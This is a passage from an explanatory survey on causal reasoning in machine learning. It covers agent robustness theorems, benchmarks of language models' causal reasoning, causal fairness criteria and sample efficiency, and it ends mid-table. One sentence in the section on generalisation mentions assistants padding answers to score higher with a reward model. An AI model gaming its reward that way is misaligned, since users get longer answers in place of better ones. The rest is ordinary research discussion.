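An agent's decisions can reveal its causal model, as an invented example shows. An agent bets on whether the farmer's pavement will be slippery, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. We tell it that someone will switch the sprinkler on with probability p and will otherwise dry the pavement. If q is the chance that the pavement is slippery when the sprinkler is on, the overall chance is p·q, so the best bet changes from "dry" to "slippery" when p·q rises past 1/2. If the agent changes its bet at p = 0.625, then q must be 0.8.

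Next we tell the agent that someone will switch the sprinkler off with probability p and will otherwise wet the pavement. If the agent changes its bet at p = 0.714, the same kind of calculation gives a 30% chance of a slippery pavement with the sprinkler off. So the sprinkler raises the chance from 30% to 80%, and we found this out without asking the agent about causes.

Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same trick on whole graphs. Write σ for a shift, U for the agent's utility, π for its policy and π* for the best policy under that shift. The agent's regret is what it loses by not acting optimally, and the theorem needs this to stay small:

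E[U | π*, σ] − E[U | π, σ] ≤ δ, for every shift σ

The conditions are demanding:

- The agent's decision must not affect the environment. Predicting a label qualifies. A long conversation doesn't, because each answer influences what the user writes next.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment's variables are distributed, since otherwise there is nothing to adapt to.
- The agent must cope with every local intervention on every environment variable, including variables it can't see, and with every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention sets, shifts or flips a variable without consulting any other variable.
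- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its job easier, so the result also covers agents that manage without being told.

If the agent has zero regret, its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, except in a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If its regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the graph may omit weak arrows. Conversely, an accurate causal model is sufficient to find good decisions under all these shifts.

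"Learned a causal model" means that an observer could reconstruct one from the agent's decisions. The theorem doesn't require the network to contain a graph or the agent to be able to answer causal questions in words.

The theorem also doesn't imply that developers must train explicitly for causal reasoning. Its proof doesn't depend on how the agent was trained, so a plain next-word predictor that met the conditions would also have a causal model. But ordinary training isn't guaranteed to produce such a predictor. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but an agent can't learn one that its data don't identify. If a dataset contains only X and Y from one environment, X → Y and Y → X can fit it equally well.

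The range of shifts matters most in practice. Nastl and Hardt found that ordinary models coped well when they moved between states or hospitals, and that is compatible with the theorem, because such moves are a tiny part of what it demands. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to have learned some causal knowledge, though less of it. (The invariance argument recommends one predictor for every shift. Here the agent may change its decision each time.)

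The later paper *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that if an agent can pursue many goals, an observer can recover from it a model of how its actions change the state of the environment. This model may leave some causal relations between variables undetermined. An agent that optimises only its immediate reward doesn't need even that much causal knowledge. The paper suggests that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge, so an agent that handles many tasks may need less of it than one that handles many distribution shifts.

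### Can a model learn about causes from text?

Robust agents may need causal knowledge, but it is unclear whether a language model can learn it from text. Sceptics have called language models "causal parrots" that recite causal statements from their training data. Judea Pearl makes a more principled version of this objection. He argues that a system that only fits observed data can learn only associations, the lowest rung of his ladder of causation, whatever it optimises.

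On this view, a model trained on a fixed body of text could remain causally confused however large it grew, just as a longer log wouldn't help the chat company if nobody recorded user type.

One reply is that text can contain clues about variables nobody recorded. A large model might infer the user's type from the wording of the messages, and people also write about confounders and explain how they found them. The sceptic can answer that the model can't check its guess about the hidden variable without intervening. That seems right to me for any particular unrecorded confounder, but it leaves open whether a model can learn from text how to check.

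*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can learn active causal strategies from passive training. Its premise is that text contains interventions as well as observations. A scientific paper reports interventions and their results, and these are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper.

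In the simplest experiment, an agent faced five linked variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every episode. It had five steps to intervene on the variables, and then had to make one of them as large as possible. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of an expert who tried each variable in turn and then chose the best action. D never influenced E in the recordings, even indirectly, but in the test changing D was the main way to change E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices were closer to the best strategy than to any of four simpler rules, two of which were based on correlations.

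In one test, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word, played a text game. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could handle the third only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results contradict the claim that passive training can't produce a general strategy for experimenting, but not Pearl's point about observational data, because the recordings contained interventions and the agent could intervene again during the test. The self-delusion problem didn't arise because the expert had no hidden knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues add that their graphs were small and that active training will generally produce more robust strategies.

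### Early training studies

Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations and independences. Assuming no hidden variables, a claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits them. For example, suppose A and B both correlate with C but are independent of each other. Only A → C ← B fits, so "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose all three correlate with each other, but A and C are independent given B. Then A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all fit, and "A directly causes B" is invalid because it's true only in the first.

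The dataset has about 208,000 such problems with two to six variables. Because most claims are invalid, Jin and colleagues scored models by F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are valid (precision) with the share of valid claims that the model accepts (recall). In 2023, GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for random guessing.

Fine-tuning on the problems seemed to fix this. Jin and colleagues then retested the same models with the claims reworded or the variables renamed from A, B, C to Z, Y, X.

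| Fine-tuned model | Original test | Reworded claims | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-2 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

Neither change affects the right answer. Renaming the variables hurt the best model most on claims about indirect causes. Before the renaming, it accepted every valid claim that one variable was an indirect effect of another. Afterwards it accepted 18% of them, although most of the claims it accepted were still valid. The model had evidently learned to recognise valid claims partly by the letters used to name the variables.

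Prompting did better on small problems. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024) broke each problem into subquestions that followed a standard algorithm for recovering graphs. Accuracy was close to 100% with up to four variables and fell with five or six.

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried to teach the rules of causal reasoning to a transformer with only 67 million parameters, using 175,000 demonstrations such as "X causes Y. Y causes Z. Does X cause Z? Yes." The training graphs were chains of three to six variables, some with reversed arrows, and the test graphs had branches and up to twelve variables. Accuracy on this transitivity rule was 88% with five variables and 68% with twelve, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained only on chains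 without reversed arrows scored 72% and 62%, so variety in the demonstrations helped.

A harder rule, d-separation, determines from a graph whether two variables become independent once certain others are known. On this rule, the small model's accuracy fell from 70% with five variables to 52% with twelve, hardly better than guessing.

Vashishtha and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the transitivity examples, and its F1 on Corr2Cause rose from 18 to 37. That beats GPT-4's 29, but BART, an older and much smaller model, had scored 33 without causal training in Jin and colleagues' tests. Only 28% of the claims that the fine-tuned Llama accepted were valid.

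These results come from older models. The failure on renamed variables is still a useful warning about fine-tuning, but we can't judge what a current model can do from GPT-4's 2023 score.

### Newer training and newer tests

Recent studies train models on questions whose answers a program can check. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, gave Qwen2.5 models complete causal graphs of ten yes-or-no variables and asked for probabilities. They compared fine-tuning on the answers alone with reinforcement learning, in which the model reasoned first and was rewarded for correct answers. They also trained models on one type of question (observation, intervention or counterfactual) and tested them on the others.

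In models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning carried over to the other types better than fine-tuning did. It also reduced basic mistakes such as confusing an intervention with an observation. With 3 billion parameters, it did worse than fine-tuning because the model rarely reasoned successfully to begin with and training led it to stop reasoning. Some of the advantage probably comes from reasoning itself, because a 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned without extra training beat one fine-tuned to answer directly.

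*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) generates training problems automatically. A language model writes a small causal system as a Python program, adding one variable at a time, and running the program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or counterfactual. A 3-billion-parameter model then trained on its own correct solutions. Most of the training systems used meaningless four-letter names, so that this model couldn't answer from memory.

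| Model | Nonsense variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, no CauSim training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no CauSim training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The gains from causal training extended to medical systems and to descriptions in ordinary language that the model hadn't trained on. But a slightly larger and newer model with no causal training did better on the medical problems. A developer who wants better causal answers may therefore gain more from a stronger base model than from causal training.

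The 2026 scores on CLadder look much higher. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's software. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for the original GPT-4.

They then trained a random forest, a simple classifier, using only surface features of the questions, such as length, certain phrases and which of two probabilities was larger. It scored 87%. Many questions about the effect of a treatment give two probabilities and ask whether the treatment raises the chance of something, so comparing the two numbers is usually enough to answer them. CLadder has been public since 2023, so current models may have learned such patterns in training.

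Removing the graph and the background conditions from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weren't reasoning causally. The result is suggestive, but a careful person who saw two probabilities and no graph might compare them too. Even with the probabilities removed, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Part of that margin is also unsurprising, because the wording alone determines the answer to some CLadder questions.

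On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names, every model without special training scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. However, GPT-5.5 had answered 94% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals correctly, so it's odd that it and a 3-billion-parameter model both scored exactly at chance on CounterBench. This may be partly because the prompt asked for a one-word answer. Someone should rerun the test with a freer format before treating it as a measure of what these models can do.

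A 2026 model's CLadder score therefore can't show how well it reasons about causes. Clarke and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier on the same public data and counting only how far a language model outperforms it. Tests of whether models can find causes for themselves are even newer. One example is *ACED-Bench* (2026), which evaluates how agents acquire causal evidence and act on it.

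### Better causal answers and better generalisation

Under the original proposal, models would generalise better as well as answer causal questions better. For example, toxicity filters would keep working on new kinds of comment, and assistants wouldn't pad their answers to score higher with a reward model. None of the training studies described here tested for this kind of generalisation. Astorga and colleagues come closest because their tests are the broadest, but each test is still a question about what would happen under an intervention or a counterfactual.

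A convincing study would need two copies of one model, one trained on causal problems and the other on equally hard problems in, say, logic or arithmetic, because practice at any kind of reasoning might help. Researchers would then compare the copies on tasks that never mention causes but whose data differ between training and testing.

Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests another test, which is to describe a shift to the model and see whether its decisions change as they should. Suppose a model uses the chat company's old log to forecast votes. If we tell it that the company has swapped its layouts, its forecast for long answers should drop from 82% to 58%.

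### Calling causal software

Zhang and colleagues proposed letting the model hand causal calculations to a program instead. This approach is hard to improve on when the question states all the mechanisms. In the CauSim test on nonsense variables, the prompt contained the causal system as code, and GPT-5.5 still got fewer than half of the answers right. A model that could run the code wouldn't have to trace ten variables itself.

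Most real questions aren't written as code, so the hard part becomes translating them into it. Astorga and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-7B turn the rules of a clinical stroke scale into a working causal program. It succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts when it wrote the program all at once, and in 52 when it added one variable at a time. On two small textbook networks, adding variables one at a time raised the number of successes from 69 to 84 on one and from 51 to 74 on the other. Stronger models should translate better, but translation mistakes are easy to miss because the program still runs.

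If the model leaves user type out of the chat company's graph, for example, the software will wrongly attribute higher approval to long answers, even though its arithmetic is correct. No program can detect the omission from the remaining columns. But because the model has to write its graph down, someone who knows the product can notice that user type is missing.

Software also helps only when the model recognises a causal question and calls the software. An assistant that has learned to write long answers because enthusiasts happened to receive them will keep doing so, since nothing in an ordinary request prompts it to run a causal analysis of its own behaviour.

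## Keeping a model fair when the population changes

Zhang, Bauer and colleagues also expected causal methods to improve fairness. A model that meets a fairness criterion in one population can fail it in another, even if the model hasn't changed.

Suppose a classifier screens two groups of 1,000 people for a disease that half of each group has. It flags 80% of the people who have the disease (its true positive rate) and 20% of those who don't (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 400 sick people and 100 healthy ones in each group, so 80% of its positive predictions are right. Then the share of people with the disease falls to 20% in one group. If nothing else changes, the classifier flags 160 of the 200 sick people there and 160 of the 800 healthy ones. Its error rates are still equal across the groups, but only 50% of its positive predictions in that group are right.

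Before the change, the classifier met three common criteria:

- Equalised odds: the true and false positive rates are the same in every group.
- Predictive parity: positive predictions are right equally often in every group.
- Demographic parity: the classifier flags the same share of every group.

Only equalised odds survives. Demographic parity fails because the classifier now flags 32% of one group and 50% of the other.

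But equalised odds is not always the criterion that still holds after the population changes. Suppose instead that the classifier flags everyone with a certain risk factor, which half of each group has. Of the people with the factor, 80% fall ill, compared with 20% of those without it. The starting figures are the same as before. Now suppose the share with the risk factor falls to 20% in one group.

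| In the group that changes | Before | Disease becomes rarer | Risk factor becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Positive predictions that are right | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In this case, predictive parity still holds after the change, but equalised odds doesn't. A developer can't distinguish the two cases using data from before the change, so they need to know what causes what. Comparing accuracy between the groups wouldn't reveal a problem in either case.

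### Reading the answer off a graph

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out which criteria each kind of graph supports in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. In label shift, the label causes the features, and the groups differ only in how common the label is. Any model that doesn't see the group then has the same error rates in every group, however good or bad the model is. In covariate shift, the features cause the label, and the same features carry the same risk in every group. The best possible model is equally well calibrated for all groups, so a score of 80% means an 80% risk in each of them. If the groups differ in how a disease shows up in the features, or in their risk given the same features, neither guarantee holds for a model that doesn't see the group.

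Telling the model which group a person belongs to restores calibration but can greatly reduce a group's true positive rate. In the first example, the correct probabilities for the group with the rarer disease are 50% for the people flagged and 6% for the rest, instead of 80% and 20%. If a hospital treats everybody whose risk is above 60%, it will treat nobody in that group, and the group's true positive rate will drop to zero. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions across them.

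Pfohl and colleagues warn against treating every performance gap between groups as a fault in the model, because performance will often differ even when the model is the best one for each group. They suggest also comparing groups after reweighting the data to remove known differences between them. If the chance of entering the dataset depends on both the label and the group, even that comparison can mislead unless we know how the data were selected.

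For text, the causal graph depends on where the label comes from. A reviewer's opinion causes the words of the review, so equalised odds is the natural criterion for a sentiment classifier if only the share of happy reviewers changes. If two groups express the same opinion in different words, equalised odds is no longer guaranteed to hold after the change. Toxicity labels usually come from raters who have read the comment, so the text causes the label. A well-calibrated toxicity filter should stay calibrated when people start writing about different things, provided the raters' standards stay the same, but its error rates may begin to differ more between groups.

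### Equal error rates and stable performance

*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) connects fairness to robustness when the label causes the features. In its example, detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, pneumonia and the patient's sex both affect the image. The two are correlated in the data, although neither causes the other. An ordinary model can use signs of the patient's sex as a shortcut, which works until the correlation changes.

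Let R(v, y) be the model's average error for people in group v with true label y. Its overall error is

Σ P(y) · [ P(v = 0 | y) · R(0, y) + P(v = 1 | y) · R(1, y) ], summing over y

A change in the correlation between sex and pneumonia alters only the weights P(v | y). If the model's predictions have the same distribution in both groups for each true label, then R(0, y) = R(1, y), and the weights do not affect the model's error. This condition, called separation, is a stricter form of equalised odds for scores. Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best model with stable error satisfies separation. That model generally violates demographic parity, since a group with more pneumonia should receive more positive predictions.

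The result covers changes that leave the overall share of positives fixed. The screening example meets this condition if the disease rate rises to 80% in one group and falls to 20% in the other. The overall error stays at 20%, but the share of positive predictions that are correct becomes 94% in the first group and 50% in the second, so a positive result is less reliable for people in the second group even though the overall error hasn't changed.

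The experiment used 21,232 X-ray studies. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Across the six test sets, that figure ranged from 10% to 95%. A plain neural network did best on data like the training data, but got worse quickly as the correlation weakened or reversed. A model trained for demographic parity learned to use sex in the opposite direction. The most stable model was trained on data reweighted so that sex and pneumonia were uncorrelated, with a penalty for differences between the sexes, but it lost some accuracy on data like the original training data.

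Makar and D'Amour measured fairness gaps only on data resembling the training set. This matters less than it seems for equalised odds, because the test sets differ only in how many patients come from each combination of sex and diagnosis. Apart from sampling noise, a fixed model therefore has the same gap on all of them, whether large or small.

### When several things change at once

Real populations rarely change in only one respect. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, add a variable S to the graph for the place the data come from. The demographic parity gap carries over if the features have the same distribution in both places within each group. The equalised-odds gap carries over if they have the same distribution among people who share both group and label:

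demographic parity gap: X independent of S, given A

equalised-odds gap: X independent of S, given A and Y

where A is the group, X the features and Y the label.

The first case is a model that identifies skin conditions, trained on 12,024 cases from two US states. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on similar American cases, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. Statistical tests showed that the Colombian patients were older, that some conditions were more or less common even after adjusting for age and sex, and that the images differed even after adjusting for age, sex and condition. Neither independence condition held, so the graph gave no reason to expect fairness to carry over.

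The second case was a model that predicts long stays in intensive care. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1% to 2.7%. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7%, but that figure alone doesn't show that patients aged 45 to 64 went from being under-served to being over-served.

These tests need labelled data from the new population. They are most useful for finding out why fairness has failed, or for checking a small sample before a wider launch. Failing to detect a difference in a small sample is weak evidence that there is none.

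### Counterfactual fairness

The criteria so far compare groups. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose one for individuals. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. For a person with features x in group a, this requires

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction this person would have received in group a′. Finding it takes the same three steps as the question about the farmer's colleague, with the person's group in place of the sprinkler.

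Kusner and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars but don't drive more aggressively. Let a driver's liking for red cars be X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. If two drivers both have U = 1 but only the second belongs to the group, the first has X = 1 and the second has X = 2. An insurer that looks only at X charges the second driver more. An insurer that also knows A can subtract it from X and charge both drivers the same, so using ethnicity makes the price fair in this example.

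*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that this definition is close to demographic parity, which requires the distribution of predictions to be the same for each group. If the group shares no causes with a person's other circumstances and the data are not a selected sample, averaging the equation above over everyone gives demographic parity.

Selection changes the answer, as Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. They assume that neither the group nor the label affects the other and consider three sources of bias:

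| Source of bias | Example | Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Police record more of one group's crimes | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Sick people and wealthier people get more laboratory tests | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the features | Only certain kinds of customer use a bank | Calibration |

A developer who knows how the bias arose can therefore check an unobservable criterion by measuring an observable one. Under the same assumption, a counterfactually fair predictor is also easy to build. The developer trains an ordinary model that takes group membership as an input, computes its prediction for a person as if they belonged to each group in turn, and averages those predictions, weighting each by that group's share of the population.

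Anthis and Veitch tested this on census income data with a simulated group and simulated bias, then measured accuracy in the unbiased population. When the bias came from wrong labels, the fair predictor was 82.0% accurate and the ordinary one 80.3%, while a model trained on unbiased data reached 86.7%. When the bias came from selection on the label, the fair predictor was 1.0 point more accurate, and when it came from selection on the features, there was no difference. The experiment supports the claim that fairness need not reduce accuracy once the bias is gone, but the gains were small even though the data were built to match the theory.

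### Fair and unfair paths

Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of group membership on a decision as unfair, which can be too strict. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. The paper treats the effect of sex through choice of department as fair, but not a direct effect of sex on the decision.

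An invented example shows how to separate the direct and indirect effects. Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women apply to an easy department that admits 60% of men, and everyone else applies to a hard one that admits 20% of men. Each department's admission rate for women is 5 percentage points lower than for men. Then 52% of men and 23% of women get in, a gap of 29 points. If women applied to the departments in the same proportions as men, 47% of them would get in. The direct effect is therefore 47 − 52 = −5 points, and the indirect effect, through choice of department, is 23 − 47 = −24 points.

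A path-specific effect is an effect along chosen arrows only. Path-specific fairness requires the effect along the unfair arrows to be zero. If every path from the group to the decision counts as unfair, the criterion can reduce to counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes. The calculation is valid only if nothing unrecorded affects both choice of department and admission. The calculation also can't determine whether the department path is fair. Somebody who thinks that schools steered women away from the departments that were easier to get into would count that path as unfair.

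### Swapping a name or a pronoun

The usual fairness test for a language model changes "he" to "she" in a prompt, or one name to another, and compares the answers. This only approximates counterfactual fairness, because the rest of the prompt stays the same. If a male job applicant had been born a woman, the CV might show a different subject of study or two years out of work caring for a child. The swap is closer to a test of gender's direct effect, with all the intermediate steps held fixed, so a model could pass it and still mark down every applicant with a career gap.

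A swap may also change more than sex. A first name can suggest age, class or religion too, so a different answer may not be a response to sex. Using many names helps with this. In a medical question, the correct answer may depend on sex, so it also helps to read the answers.

A deeper objection is that nobody can intervene on a person's race the way a farmer sets a sprinkler. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom an algorithm rates as high-risk, and ask which world counts as the one where he is White. His parents might be White, or only his more distant ancestors might differ. He might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also points out that one must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the real one. Two analysts who choose differently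 can disagree about whether the same model is fair, and no data can settle which of them is right.

The objection is much weaker against the swap test, since anybody can edit a prompt. A developer can avoid the problem by claiming only what the edit shows, which is whether the model's answer depends on the name. Makar and D'Amour avoid it by using separation, which requires no counterfactual about a person.

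### Fairness methods for language models

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) apply path-specific fairness to generated text. In one example, an analyst wants to test an employment service on fictional job applicants. The prompts give sex and age, and the model supplies education, employment and salary. The analyst wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary but accepts effects that run through education.

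The CFG method first identifies the variables in the request and estimates how they are distributed in survey data. It then takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one. The user chooses which effects to remove, and an algorithm adjusts the survey data accordingly. Finally, CFG draws an education, a job and a salary from the adjusted data and tells the language model to write a story containing them.

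Okanović and colleagues tested four open models, with 4 to 31 billion parameters, on three US surveys and one synthetic population. When they removed all effects, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed effects through education, a salary gap remained, as intended. The four models gave very similar results, as expected, because the sampler chooses the salaries and the language model only writes them up. The models followed the instructions faithfully, but this doesn't show that they have become less biased, and they would presumably return to their original biases if asked for a story without CFG.

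The paper's theorem indicates that, with all directed effects of sex removed, men and women of the same age get the same distribution of salaries, whatever mix of ages the user asks for. The overall averages can still differ. If average salaries are $40,000 at age 30 and $50,000 at age 50, and the user asks for 30-year-old women and 50-year-old men, the men's average will be $10,000 higher. A change in the labour market is harder to handle than a change in the prompts, because CFG would need new survey data and perhaps a new graph. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that representative data may not exist and that experts may have to correct the graph.

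Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce discrimination through the reward model. They selected 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that mention demographic groups, sorted them into 60 bins by group, and applied their penalty on reward differences between bins. They then tested the trained policies on questions such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant, with the patient's group either stated or implied. Lower scores on this test mean less discrimination.

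| | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group stated, average | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Implied gender | 0.181 | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| Implied race | 0.230 | 0.181 | 0.213 |
| Implied age | 0.261 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Overall average | 0.121 | 0.084 | 0.058 |

The unconditional penalty halves the overall discrimination score, but most of the drop comes from age. Discrimination by race barely falls, so a developer worried about race would learn little from the overall average. The conditional penalty makes discrimination by implied gender worse. When the group is stated, discrimination by age rises from 0.007 to 0.018 under both penalties, although all these scores are small.

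*Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats the training data and the prompt as confounders of the relation between a language model and its output, and calls the reward model an instrumental variable. Its method, causality-aware alignment, compares the reward r of the current model's output with the reward r₀ of the original model's output for the same prompt. It then multiplies the usual PPO loss by the size of the difference, |r₀ − r|, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

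The causal language adds little to this. An instrument has to vary independently of the confounders, but the method uses one fixed reward model, trained on human labels that may be biased. Xia and colleagues concede that their reward models may not qualify as instruments. In *Meta Review of Paper1770 by Area Chair mboG* (2024), from ACL ARR, a peer-review service in computational linguistics, the area chair recommended the paper but described the method as "an easy tweak to PPO". One reviewer asked whether it amounted to scaling the loss for each sample, and Xia and colleagues agreed that one could see it that way.

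The tweak worked in tests. It lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.083 under ordinary PPO to 0.049, and two toxicity classifiers not used in training also gave lower scores. A reviewer wondered whether PPO needed longer training, but after 1,100 steps its score on validation data was still 0.110, compared with 0.074 for the tweaked version. The tests covered toxicity, sentiment and slanted news summaries, but did not compare how the model treats different groups of people.

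### Which studies changed the population

| Study | Tested on a changed population | Tested only without a change |
|---|---|---|
| Schrouff and colleagues | Gaps between groups, in two real medical shifts | |
| Makar and D'Amour | Predictive performance, on resampled X-rays | Gaps between groups |
| Anthis and Veitch | Accuracy, after removing simulated bias | Gaps between groups |
| Okanović and colleagues | | Effects of sex and race in generated stories |
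| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | | Discrimination scores |
| Xia and colleagues | | Toxicity, sentiment and news bias |

Only Schrouff and colleagues measured gaps between groups before and after a real shift, and they found that fairness did not carry over. None of the three language-model studies ran such a test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested on questions that differed from their training conversations, but they didn't compare one population with another.

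A developer can start by resampling existing labelled data so that positives become rarer in one group, then checking how predictive parity and demographic parity change, as in the screening example. Testing what happens when people write differently or raters apply new standards requires labelled examples from the new population. The sample has to be large enough in every group. If each of two groups includes 100 people with the disease, and the true positive rate is about 80%, the difference between the groups' rates has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

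## Judging claims that causal methods need less data

Zhang, Bauer and colleagues also expected causal methods to improve sample efficiency. That could mean three things, each of which needs separate evidence: a causal graph leaves a model with less to learn, the graph reduces the data needed to update the model when something changes, or the model learns more per label from a well-chosen intervention than from an ordinary example.

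### Fewer numbers to learn

Take a chain of ten yes-or-no variables, X1 → X2 → … → X10, in which each variable depends directly only on the one before it. A table with a probability for every combination has 1,024 entries, and 1,023 of them are free because they must add up to 1. The causal factorisation is

P(X1) · P(X2 | X1) · … · P(X10 | X9)

The chain needs one parameter for X1 and two for each of the other nine variables, 19 in total. With d free parameters and n examples, a fitted model's average KL divergence from the true distribution is roughly d/(2n). Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 51,000 examples for the full table and 950 for the chain.

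This saving comes from the missing arrows. If each variable depended directly on all the earlier ones, the factorisation would need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 parameters, as many as the table. The direction of the arrows doesn't affect the saving, because the same distribution written backwards, from P(X10) and P(X9 | X10) down to P(X1 | X2), also has 19 parameters and fits equally well.

A language model predicts each word from all the preceding ones, so its graph has no missing arrows to exploit. Unlike a table, a neural network also already shares what it learns between similar contexts. The drop from 1,023 to 19 parameters is therefore weak evidence of how much data a causally trained language model would save.

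### Cheaper updates after a change

Causal direction matters once something changes. The principle of independent mechanisms holds that the process producing each variable from its direct causes is a separate module, so one can change without the others. A further assumption is that real changes usually affect only a few modules. The chat company's layout swap was one such change, because it altered how often each type of user received long answers but not how often each type approved.

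In the ten-variable chain, changing the mechanism for X5 alters two numbers in the causal factorisation but generally 13 in the backward one, because the distributions of X5 to X10 all shift.

| Mechanism that changes | Numbers to relearn, causal order | Numbers to relearn, backward order |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 19 |
| X5 | 2 | 13 |
| X10 | 2 | 3 |

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) compared a model with the correct causal direction to one with the direction reversed, using a cause and an effect that each had ten possible values. Both models fitted the original data equally well. When the distribution of the cause changed, the correct model had 9 parameters to relearn and the reversed model had 99. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the correct model adapted faster, but its lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples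 and eventually vanished, so the advantage matters mainly when new data are scarce.

Counting parameters can also be a misleading way to predict how fast a model adapts. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that the usual guarantees for gradient descent depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many there are. They also tried changing the effect instead of the cause, so that the effect no longer depended on the cause. The model that reversed cause and effect adapted faster with one way of generating the data, and neither model had a clear lead with another.

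In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) found that causal models adapted fastest in simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables, especially when data were scarce and the causal graph had few arrows. But they gave the models the right variables and ruled out hidden confounders, advantages that a developer working with text doesn't have.

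### Whether the text or the label came first

Language datasets have a causal direction too, which depends on how people collected them. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, generally treat whatever existed first as the cause. People write a summary after the article, so a summarisation model predicts an effect from its cause. A sentiment classifier is anti-causal because it predicts the opinion that led someone to write a review. In question answering, the direction varies by dataset. For SQuAD, people picked a passage and then wrote a question about it, whereas Natural Questions started from search queries.

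If mechanisms are independent, the causal direction between input and label should affect two common ways of learning from fewer labels. Semi-supervised learning adds unlabelled inputs to a small labelled set. The extra inputs may help when the input is the effect, but they shouldn't when it is the cause, because its distribution then holds no information about how the label arises. Domain adaptation adjusts a trained model using a few labelled examples from a new domain. It should work better when the input is the cause, because the mechanism that produces the label carries over to the new domain.

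Jin and colleagues collected published results to check both predictions.

| Average improvement | Input is the cause | Input is the effect |
|---|---|---|
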